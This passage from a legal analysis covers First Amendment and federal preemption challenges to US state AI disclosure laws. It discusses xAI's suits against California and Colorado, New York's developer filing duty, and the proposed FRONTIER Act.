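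The leading AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use a model (quoted in Reason, 2026). But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is harder for the state to meet than *Zauderer*, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later.

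xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

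A filing that states only a company's name, owners and training compute should be easier to defend than AB 2013, because those details are factual and hardly controversial. Risk assessments are more vulnerable. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a Ninth Circuit decision that applied strict scrutiny to a California law because it required online services "to opine on" the risks their products posed to children. A developer could make the same objection to SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk. California could answer that the summaries concern the developer's own product, while the children's law drew companies into judging other people's speech.

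Filing confidentially may not avoid the First Amendment problem. The reports required by the children's law were also confidential, available only to the attorney general on request, but the court still treated them as compelled speech. A confidential filing probably interferes less with a company's public message, but developers would cite that case to argue that the First Amendment still applies.

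Federal appeals from New York go to the Second Circuit, which isn't bound by Ninth Circuit decisions. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit used the lenient *Zauderer* test to uphold a Vermont law that required labels on light bulbs containing mercury, even though the law wasn't aimed at deceptive advertising. This makes New York a less promising place than California to challenge a factual filing.

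### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but it hasn't done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Trump administration has also tried to counter state AI laws through Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the task force has to win in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026, and Colorado's was the only one the order had named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

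In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order (Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). It argued that Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against a duty to file a list of owners. Colorado replaced the law in May before any court had ruled, so the case set no precedent on preemption either.

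Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't bind courts, and EPIC disputes that the agency can override state laws.

Political pressure has had more effect so far. Utah's HB 286 would have required developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans. In February the White House told a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back (Keith, *Panelists Debate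 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

A federal statute would be the serious threat to state filing duties. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed displacing state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

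That wording would clearly threaten new state rules like California's incident reports. It might not affect New York's disclosure statement, because a list of owners and contact persons contains no information about risk. New York could also argue that a duty it enacted before the federal law isn't new. A developer could reply that the statement is part of an act about catastrophic risk and is required so that DIGIT knows whom to supervise.

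Trahan's outline of 19 November would change the bill to let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, though she has not released the full text. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Under her version, someone would have to decide whether a state requirement to file information about owners is "more protective" than a federal law that may not require such a filing. As of early December, no federal statute displaces Section 1428, and a developer that skips the January filing in the hope that one will pass would owe $1,000 for each day it waits.
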